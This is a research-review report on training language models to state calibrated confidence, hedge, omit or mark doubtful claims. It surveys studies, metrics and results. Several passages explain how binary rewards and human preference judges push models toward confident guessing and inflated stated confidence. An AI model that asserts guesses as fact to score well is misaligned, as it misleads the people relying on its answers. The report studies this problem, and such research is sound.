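# Finetuning language models to state their uncertainty in words, compared with omitting or marking doubtful fragments

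## Three ways to handle a claim the model doubts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or with scores for its own outputs, until it answers questions the way they want. The finished model answers nearly every question, in much the same tone whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call its fluent false statements hallucinations.

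Finetuning can also teach a model to show which of its claims are doubtful. Researchers have trained models to state a degree of confidence, to leave doubtful parts out, and to keep doubtful parts under a fixed warning label. All three methods need some quantity inside the model that tends to be high for true claims and low for false ones. "Confidence" and "doubt" refer here to that quantity, without implying anything about whether the model has experiences.

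### Why models assert what they do not know

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so for each person 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. They reduce the problem to the simpler one of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove that a model that has only been pretrained must generate errors at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of mis-sorting statements. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one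 should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false claims on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and returns "I don't know" to everything else. Avoiding error this way means withholding answers, so the practical problem is deciding how much to withhold and where.

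Finetuning could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual way of grading favours guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which is never less than the zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading. They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This argument about incentives predicts what developers will get if they tune a model for such scores, but it doesn't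 establish how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from that tuning.

Human preferences encourage the same behavior. Many developers finetune models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the judges often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. As a result, a plausible made-up answer can receive more reward than an admission of ignorance.

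The finetuning examples may also contribute to hallucination. If a person writes an example answer full of facts that the network didn't learn in pretraining, the network learns to produce similar details without knowing the facts behind them. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), which introduces a method for training models to omit or mark doubtful fragments, cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues in which finetuning on unfamiliar material increased hallucination.

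### Internal confidence

The three wrong birthdays were all different, so someone who saw all three would have known not to trust any of them. One of the two common ways to estimate a model's internal confidence works the same way, by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how far the answers agree. If nine samples out of ten give the same date, the confidence is 0.9.

The other way to measure a model's confidence is to look at its probabilities directly. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Free text is harder because one fact can be worded in many ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are the same answer,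 yet they split the probability between them. The usual solution is to sample many answers and group them by meaning before measuring the spread. This works, but Yang and colleagues put the extra computation for such methods at 2 to 20 times that of a single answer, or more. That is a good reason to want a model that expresses its confidence within the answer.

Agreement is not truth, though. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, separate the two with a measure that they call output consistency:

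consistency = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a question has four options and the model puts 0.97 on a wrong one and 0.01 on each of the others, consistency is 0.88, but the chance of a right answer is 0.01. Consistency therefore can't distinguish a model with a fixed misconception from one that knows the answer.

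Reinforcement learning may distort a model's probabilities but leave most of the information in them intact. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities matched the frequency of right answers well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. The later GPT-4o shows a similar distortion. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested it on factual questions with four options and had to flatten its probabilities heavily before they matched its accuracy. Still, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 90% of the time.

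Kumaran and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a model's behaviour makes use of that information. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. Then they added a fifth option for declining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer (in fact all had one). GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. When they pushed the activity both ways along this direction, the share of declined questions went from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other, so confidence at least partly drives the decision.

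The GPT-4o result is less impressive as risk management, because the model lost more right answers than wrong ones. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 36.3 to 13.4, while right answers fell from 63.7 to 30.0. A strict cut-off on the model's own token probabilities would have done better, because they rank the answers well.

Asking a model to state its confidence in words without training it to do so gives an even less reliable measure, and sometimes a useless one. Yax and colleagues asked ten open-weight models to estimate, before answering, their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right. The correlation between these estimates and actual accuracy was 0.04. Kumaran and colleagues got more useful results from larger models, which rated answers they had already given on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Those ratings separated right answers from wrong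 ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for the probabilities. The two results do not really conflict, because the studies used different models and questions, and one asked for the rating before the answer and the other after it. In both, the stated confidence was less informative than it could have been, which is the problem finetuning tries to fix.

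### One biography, four ways

In the rest of this report, a fragment is a piece of an answer that can be right or wrong by itself, such as a factual statement, a step of a calculation, or a line of code.

Verbalized uncertainty is a statement, in the model's own output, of how likely its answer or one of its claims is to be right. It may be a number, such as "90% confidence", an example from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, or it may be a hedge, a word or phrase like "probably" or "I think" that expresses uncertainty without a number. Omission leaves a doubtful fragment out of the answer, either silently or with a notice such as "Unsure from here". Marking keeps the fragment and attaches a fixed label, such as "Uncertain", which has no degrees. Abstention declines the whole question. (Usage varies on the last one. Wen, Yao and colleagues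 (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, count expressions of uncertainty as a form of abstention too, and speak of partial abstention when a model both declines and answers.)

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Someone asks for a short biography of Tora Lindvik, a botanist who never existed, and the model has five claims to offer:

| Claim | Internal confidence | True? |
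|---|---|---|
| 1. She was a Norwegian botanist. | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2. She was born in Bergen. | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3. She studied in Copenhagen. | 0.60 | Yes |
| 4. She led an expedition to Greenland in 1931. | 0.60 | No |
| 5. She died in Tromsø. | 0.20 | No |

With percentages, the answer reads:

> Tora Lindvik was a Norwegian botanist (95%). She was born in Bergen (90%). She studied in Copenhagen (60%). She led an expedition to Greenland in 1931 (60%). She died in Tromsø (20%).

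With hedges:

> Tora Lindvik was almost certainly a Norwegian botanist, and very likely born in Bergen. She probably studied in Copenhagen and probably led an expedition to Greenland in 1931. She may have died in Tromsø, but this is unlikely.

With marks on everything below a cut-off of 0.7:

> Tora Lindvik was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen. She studied in Copenhagen (Uncertain). She led an expedition to Greenland in 1931 (Uncertain). She died in Tromsø (Uncertain).

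And with everything below the same cut-off removed:

> Tora Lindvik was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen.

The percentages give the reader all the information the model has about its confidence in each claim. A reader can turn them into either of the last two versions by applying a cut-off of 0.7, but can't recover the percentages from those versions. The reader can also choose a different cut-off, which matters because the right one depends on the use. By the penalty formula above, 0.7 suits a reader for whom a wrong claim does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone collecting leads for an archive search would choose a lower cut-off, and someone carving a gravestone would choose a much higher one.

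The hedges show which claims the model is more confident in, but only roughly how much more. A reader who sees "probably" can't tell whether the model's confidence was 0.60 or 0.75.

Marking loses more information. The Copenhagen claim, at 0.60, is more likely true than not, while the Tromsø claim, at 0.20, is probably false, yet both get the same label. A reader with time to check only one claim can't tell which of the two is more doubtful. Marking also doesn't distinguish between the two unmarked claims, but at 0.95 and 0.90 the difference hardly matters.

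Omission loses the same distinction between 0.60 and 0.20, and it also removes the claims themselves. The reader never learns the claim about Copenhagen, which was true. Unless the answer ends with a notice, the reader cannot tell that anything is missing, since two sentences about an obscure botanist look like a complete answer. In return, the reader sees no false claims. The percentage version includes the claim that she died in Tromsø, which is probably false by the model's own estimate, and relies on the reader to notice the "20%" beside it. Abstaining from the whole answer would be safer still, but it would also remove the claims about Bergen and botany.

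No version, however well worded, can distinguish the true claim about Copenhagen from the false one about Greenland, because the model's confidence in both is 0.60.

### Measures

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often a forecaster or model is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration always describes a collection of forecasts or claims, because a single outcome cannot show whether 70% confidence was well calibrated.

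Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. It groups claims into bins by stated confidence, then averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. For example, a model might state 80% confidence in 100 claims, of which 60 are right, and 50% confidence in another 100, of which 50 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

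The Brier score is the mean, over all claims, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A claim stated with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

ECE and the Brier score can rank models in opposite orders. If half the claims in a set are true, a model that gives every claim 50% has a perfect ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. A model that gives 90% to every true claim and 10% to every false one has a worse ECE, 0.10, but a far better Brier score, 0.01. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is informative.

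Correctness and completeness judge the content of an answer and need no stated confidence. Correctness is the share of the given fragments that are right, so six right out of eight scores 0.75. Completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number wanted, so the same six score 0.5 if a full answer needs twelve. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* bases these measures on precision and recall, and counts the number wanted either as what a full answer requires or as what the pretrained model could get right. The second count penalizes a weak model less. Dropping fragments can raise correctness but never completeness. A bare "I don't know" has a completeness of zero and no correctness score, since it contains no fragments to judge.

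These measures do not fit all the treatments equally well. ECE and the Brier score need a number for every claim, but an omitted claim has none, and a hedged claim has one only after someone assigns a number to "probably". To measure correctness and completeness, someone must decide which claims count as given, and an answer with percentages gives all of them, including the one about Tromsø. Comparing the treatments therefore requires converting one kind of answer into the other, and the choice of conversion can favour one treatment.

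## Supervised finetuning on answers with a stated confidence

The most direct way to get a model to state its confidence is supervised finetuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers that already include one. For most skills, people can write the examples. They can't do so here, because the right confidence depends on the model: a sum that any adult finds trivial may deserve "19%" if this particular model usually gets such sums wrong. The examples have to start from the model's own answers, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

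1. Put a large set of questions to the model and sample one or more answers to each.
2. Assign each answer a target confidence.
3. Write that confidence into the text, as in "924. Confidence: 59%" or "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed it."
4. Finetune the model on these texts.
5. Test it on new questions, preferably of a kind that the training set lacked, and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right.

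Building the examples takes most of the compute. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report that sampling answers for one dataset took 350 hours on A100 processors, while finetuning each model took three hours on two such processors. The developer does this work once, and afterwards the model states a confidence within a single answer, using a few extra tokens.

The choice that matters most is in step 2, where researchers have used at least three different sources for the target.

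### Accuracy on a type of question

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to train a model to state its confidence in words. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and wrote CalibratedMath, a test suite with 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They split each kind into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format, since some were much harder for GPT-3 than others. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task the question came from. They took 100 questions from each sub-task, for a total of about 10,000 examples.

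The confidence labels are crude. In one example, the answer to rounding 57,368 to the nearest hundred is correctly given as 57,400, but it is labeled with 19% confidence because GPT-3 got most questions of that type wrong.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 only on addition and subtraction tasks, where its median accuracy was 21%. They then tested it on two other sets, "Multiply-divide", which was even harder, and "Multi-answer", which had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. Median accuracy on "Multi-answer" was 65%, so a model that had only learned to sound doubtful would do badly on it. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration error here is nearly the same as ECE, except that every bin holds the same number of answers.

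| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, finetuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated word, finetuned | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, finetuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
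| The same constant for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers beat every alternative by a wide margin. On Multiply-divide, their Brier score was no better than that of a constant, and their calibration error was more than twice as large. Lin and colleagues say that stated confidence generalizes reasonably well to both sets, but for numbers, that claim is hard to defend on Multiply-divide.

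For the confidence words in the table, Lin and colleagues first tried five levels from "lowest" to "highest", then replaced them with unordered names such as "john" and "tom", which worked very slightly better. So at least in this experiment, the English meaning of words like "high" didn't help the model, which learned the names as five arbitrary codes.

Because the label depends only on the type of question, GPT-3 may also have learned to recognise hard-looking questions and nothing about its own answers. To check, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On Multiply-divide, its Brier score was clearly worse than that of the finetuned GPT-3 stating its confidence in words (0.177 against 0.127). On Multi-answer, the two scores were almost level (0.297 against 0.290), though GPT-3 was better calibrated. These results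 rule out the simplest explanation, that GPT-3 relied only on these surface features, for Multiply-divide but only weaken it for Multi-answer.

### The model's own estimate

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, give each answer its own confidence target. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A few worked examples in the prompt help the model follow the format.

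Isotonic regression then corrects these raw estimates using held-out questions with known answers. It replaces each raw score with the accuracy of answers that had similar scores, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. Chaudhry and colleagues used 2,000 held-out questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 unambiguous ones from AmbigQA. They then turned each corrected score into a phrase, using a survey in which people had matched phrases to probabilities. A score between 0.87 and 0.99 becomes "almost certain" or "highly likely", one between 0.40 and 0.62 becomes "chances are about even", and one between 0.18 and 0.39 becomes "unlikely" or "I doubt".

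Chaudhry and colleagues finetuned two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. On held-out questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, the confidence phrases of all four models matched their accuracy well. To score a phrase, the researchers converted it back into a probability with the same table they had used to choose it. The result shows that the models learned the table, but not whether a reader would take "I doubt" to mean about 30%, which the section on how readers take hedges covers.

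The uncertainty phrases worked best when they came after the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is because a model writes from left to right, so a phrase at the start, such as "It is unlikely that", can influence which answer the model gives.

This source of targets fails if the model can't judge its own answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the true-or-false estimates were poorly calibrated, and isotonic regression did not correct them enough, so Chaudhry and colleagues dropped the dataset from training. That was reasonable for their purpose, but readers most need a warning on questions where a model confidently repeats a popular error. They also did not test a model on a kind of question that was missing from its training.

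### Agreement between samples

Hager and colleagues start with the measure of internal confidence from the previous section, the frequency of an answer across repeated samples. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, merged answers that differed only in wording, and counted how many times each answer appeared.

A model asked where someone was born might answer "Bergen" in 6 of 10 samples, so its uncorrected label would be "60%". The correction uses held-out questions with known answers. If 400 answers to those questions also came up in 6 of 10 samples, and 180 of them are right, the corrected label is their accuracy, "45%".

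Isotonic regression adds one adjustment, which is to pool groups when the less frequent answers are right more often. Suppose another 400 answers came up in 5 of 10 samples, and 192 of them (48%) are right. They would get a higher confidence than the more frequent answers, probably because of chance in the sample. Pooling the two groups gives 372 right out of 800, so both get a confidence of 46.5%.

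Hager and colleagues don't write the number into the text. They divide the scale into five equal levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The correction moves "Bergen" from the bottom edge of "high", which starts at 0.6, to "medium". (The method of Lin and colleagues would ignore the samples altogether. If the model gets 30% of birthplace questions right, "Bergen" gets 30%.)

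They tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. They report no ECE because the five levels have no exact numerical values. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

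| Model and test | Finetuned, one answer | Prompted for a confidence, no training | Agreement among 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.646 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.539 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.545 | 0.601 |

Finetuning did best in every row, even against a method that needs 20 samples for each new question. The untrained models' stated confidence was nearly useless. On SocialIQA, for example, Llama-3.2-3B was right on 68.4% of the answers it put in its lowest confidence level and 65.1% of those it put in its highest.

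The correction raised the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784, even though isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers. Presumably an overconfident model puts most of its answers in the top confidence levels, and the correction spreads them out so that there is more to learn. Two smaller models whose frequencies were already well calibrated gained almost nothing from it.

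The method lowers accuracy. On MMLU, the finetuned Llama-3.2-3B answered 53.2% of questions correctly, against 61.3% for the same model when prompted for a confidence. Hager and colleagues call the loss small, but eight points is a large drop. It may be partly due to the wrong answers in the training set, which give the model low-confidence examples. When Hager and colleagues raised the number of wrong answers per question from zero to three in a separate experiment with a smaller model, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. However, Chaudhry and colleagues found that filtering their examples by correctness made no significant difference, so the trade-off may depend on the model.

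Hager and colleagues leave performance on new domains to future work. Only the oldest of these three studies measured it, and only within arithmetic.

### Two levels: sure and unsure

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the smallest possible confidence scale, which has two values. They asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the answer key. They then wrote a training text with the *correct* answer, whatever the model had said, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Because "I am unsure" is a fixed label without degrees, R-Tuning is a borderline case between verbalized uncertainty and marking.

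Throughout training, this recipe pairs "I am unsure" with true answers, but the trained model has to use the phrase with answers that are often false. The recipe works only if the network learns to associate the phrase with questions that are unfamiliar to it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that labels the training data without an answer key. They sampled ten answers per question, ranked the questions by how much the answers varied, and added "I am unsure" to the half with the most variation. This version usually did as well as the one with an answer key, or better. But because half the questions are always labeled "unsure", the label only means that a question is more uncertain than others in the training set. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly gets as many "unsure" labels as one that answers 20% correctly.

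They split each dataset by topic and trained on one half of the topics. They then ranked answers by confidence and computed average precision, which is the share of right answers above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs. On the unseen topics, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached an average precision of 77.3% on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, against 64.1% with ordinary finetuning on the same data. On MMLU it reached 77.4% against 67.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, did worse than ordinary finetuning on the unseen ParaRel topics (74.6% against 78.1%).

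A reader wouldn't get this ranking from the words, though, because the stated confidence has only two values, "sure" and "unsure". Zhang and colleagues computed the ranking from the continuous token probabilities of the answer and of those two words. They name the binary scale as a limitation.

The models were also asked questions that have no answer because they rest on a false premise or an invented concept. The R-Tuned 13-billion-parameter model refused between 96% and 98% of these questions, while the ordinarily finetuned one refused at most 12%. These figures are less informative than they look, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

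### The facts or the model's own doubt

The answer in the earlier example came up in 6 of 10 samples and had an accuracy of 45%. The right label for it is "45%" if a stated confidence is meant to tell the reader how likely the answer is to be true, and "60%" if it is meant to report how settled the model is on its answer. This report calls the first goal calibration and the second faithfulness.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue for faithfulness in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They argue that calibration requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, and that models are worst at this where a warning matters most. A model that can't do this can be calibrated only by hedging all its claims equally, which makes the hedges useless. However, a model can, in principle, always report its own inconsistency.

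They add a thought experiment in which a model trained on conspiracy forums may be very confident of something false. Training it for calibration would make it produce "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its internal state. Lin and colleagues had a related worry that a model could be calibrated without being honest, by imitating a well-calibrated person. They call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally.

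The thought experiment also counts against its own conclusion, because the reader of the conspiracy-trained model would be much better off with "I'm really not sure". A faithful model states a fixed misconception with full confidence, like the model in the previous section that put 0.97 on a wrong option. A corrected number, however, depends on the questions used for the correction. On the calibration set, 6 of 10 meant 45%, but on harder questions it might mean 20%. The uncorrected frequency accurately describes the model wherever it is measured. Matching stated confidence to the facts is therefore the better target when the questions resemble the calibration set, and the case for faithfulness is strongest where nobody has an answer key.

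Yona and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing two numbers for each claim. Confidence is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording, as estimated by another language model.

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the answer

If half the samples contradict a claim and its wording has a decisiveness of 0.8, faithfulness is 0.7. To compare models, Yona and colleagues group answers into ten bins by confidence and average faithfulness with equal weight for each bin, a metric they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals its confidence, and its cMFG is 0.5 if the bins are evenly spread.

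In 2024 they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models. With an ordinary prompt, all five answered without hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the scores a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for the best current models.

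That work takes 0.5 as the score of any model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence, but only some such models score 0.5. By the formula, a model that worded every answer to suggest a confidence of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average across the bins. It would score 0.75, higher than every model in that range, even though its wording would not track its confidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most successful training method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which does not correct confidence for accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how many of the other nine samples contradicted each answer. They used a table to convert the result into a hedge, then finetuned the model on all ten hedged answers so that it would keep its original spread of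 answers and add a hedge to each. "Bergen", for example, would agree with 5 of the other 9 samples, giving it a confidence of 0.56 and the hedge "likely". With the corrected confidence of 0.45, the hedge would have been "possible".

The hedge was added in two ways. Either a second model worked it into the sentence, or a template added a sentence such as "It is likely." at the end.

| cMFG on PopQA | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
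|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Finetuned, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Finetuned, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

OLMo2 13B kept its gain on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 with hedges woven into its answers. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. A different list of hedges did as well as the original.

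This is a large improvement over 0.52 but a small one over the 0.75 of a model that calls everything "possible". The finetuned model's hedges ranged over the whole scale, so it was not simply calling everything "possible". It wrote "very likely" for Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*, on which most samples agreed, and "unlikely" for a name that few samples repeated. But cMFG doesn't show how much of the gain comes from matching hedges to confidence and how much from no longer sounding certain, which a correlation between decisiveness and confidence would show.

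A low frequency means that the model doesn't know the answer, but the table turns it into a claim that the answer is wrong. If none of the other nine samples agrees with an answer, its confidence is 0 and the table gives "impossible". OLMo2 13B with woven-in hedges used that word for about a third of the PopQA questions. When ten samples give ten different directors, each is a weak guess, but "It is impossible that X directed the film" is a strong claim, and sometimes a false one.

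Eikema and colleagues found that hedges placed within the answer worked better than hedges at the end, while Chaudhry and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different models, targets and measures, so neither result is safe to generalize.

MetaFaith, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the same goal but requires no training. It prompts a model to reflect on its own confidence while it answers. Eikema and colleagues, who compare MetaFaith with their own method, describe its gain in cMFG over ordinary prompting as slight.

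### What prompting achieves in 2026

All the finetuned models so far are small or old. For large models, prompting has always been a strong alternative. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as after finetuning on more than 2,500 examples.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same 99 TriviaQA questions. They asked for an answer and a numerical confidence together, without giving examples or training.

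| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| Brier score | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| ECE | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| AUROC of agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

A model that always stated 91% would have had a Brier score of about 0.08, so these numbers are informative. The AUROC values are also far above the 0.54 to 0.59 that Hager and colleagues got from prompting small models, although the questions were different.

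The study is small, and the models made only nine and eight errors, so one changed verdict would noticeably change the figures. Meyer and colleagues hand-checked only the answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise accuracy. Trivia questions are also a favorable setting for testing this method.

The stated confidence also depended on the wording of the question. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and either asked for the confidence again in equivalent words or asked for the probability of being wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. Finetuning on one fixed format might reduce this, but none of the work discussed here has tested that.

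The weak result for agreement is a problem for finetuning on it. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, so labels based on uncorrected agreement would mark those errors "certain". Three samples give a coarse measure of agreement, and the hundred that Hager and colleagues used would give a better one. Still, if a model's stated confidence already ranks its answers better than agreement does, finetuning on agreement could make that ranking worse.

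### How the training goes wrong

If most training examples carry the same confidence label, a model can reproduce most of them by always giving that label. Chaudhry and colleagues guard against this by capping the number of examples at each confidence level. ECE can miss the problem completely, as it did for the model in the previous section that gave every claim 50%. A model with this problem has an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score no better than *a*(1 − *a*), the score a model with accuracy *a* gets by always stating *a*.

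In a milder form, the model mostly predicts values near the middle of the scale. Eikema and colleagues trained one version of OLMo2 13B to predict its confidence directly as a number. About 98% of its predictions on PopQA fell between 0.1 and 0.7, and none was above 0.8. They found that its values were too low on questions the model answered consistently. This version still had the highest cMFG of all, 0.81, which is to be expected because middling values tend to score well on that measure.

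**Copied values and phrases.** Lin and colleagues suspect that their finetuned GPT-3 could state "96%" only if exactly that number had appeared in training. A sign of such copying is that the stated values match the training labels, with gaps between them. The loss function encourages copying because supervised finetuning treats a confidence as a string of tokens, so if the target is "70%", then "71%" counts as wrong in the same way as "5%". Training with a scoring rule, the subject of the next section, avoids this by scoring the number as a probability. GPT-3 also copied when it learned from examples in its prompt. If the examples stayed the same from question to question, it tended to repeat the confidence of the last one.

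A model can also fit crude labels too closely. Lin and colleagues set each target to the model's average accuracy on a sub-task. If that average was 50%, a model that correctly gave 100% to a right answer and 0% to a wrong one would be penalized for both. As training continued, GPT-3 matched the targets more closely, but its Brier score on single answers stopped improving or got worse, which the training loss alone would not reveal. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples.

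**Collapse on new domains.** A model may learn how often it was right in training and keep stating that confidence when the questions change. Its average confidence then stays about the same while its accuracy changes. Lin and colleagues saw some of this in their main experiment, where GPT-3 was underconfident on the easier Multi-answer questions. The problem became severe when they trained on multiplication and division instead. GPT-3 had got more than half the answers right on few of the multiplication and division sub-tasks, so confidences above 50% were rare among the labels, but they were appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks. The calibration error of the stated numbers rose from 0.164 to 0.407, slightly worse than the 0.395 from a constant confidence.

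Both sets were arithmetic, and the same model answered both. Eikema and colleagues' transfer from PopQA to other factual questions is encouraging, but that is also a small change in the type of question, and their method trains the model only to report how consistent its own answers are. A developer who wants stated confidence to stay reliable in use needs training labels that cover the whole scale and a test set on which the model's accuracy is much higher or lower than in training.

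## Rewards that make the stated confidence match accuracy

Supervised finetuning uses estimates as its target confidences, and the trained model learns the errors in them. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. A developer who trains on such a score needs to know only whether each answer was right, and doesn't need a target confidence.

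Most methods of this kind use reinforcement learning. The model answers a training question, a program scores the output, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so what the model learns depends on the scoring rule.

### Why a binary reward favours guessing

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely with a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Like the grading of most benchmarks, this reward favours guessing, since a model that doesn't know the answer can earn a point only by guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than not answering.

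A binary reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer earns one point whether the model adds "20%" or "100%", so training doesn't teach the model to lower an inflated number. Training on human preferences may even raise it. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in such training give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence.

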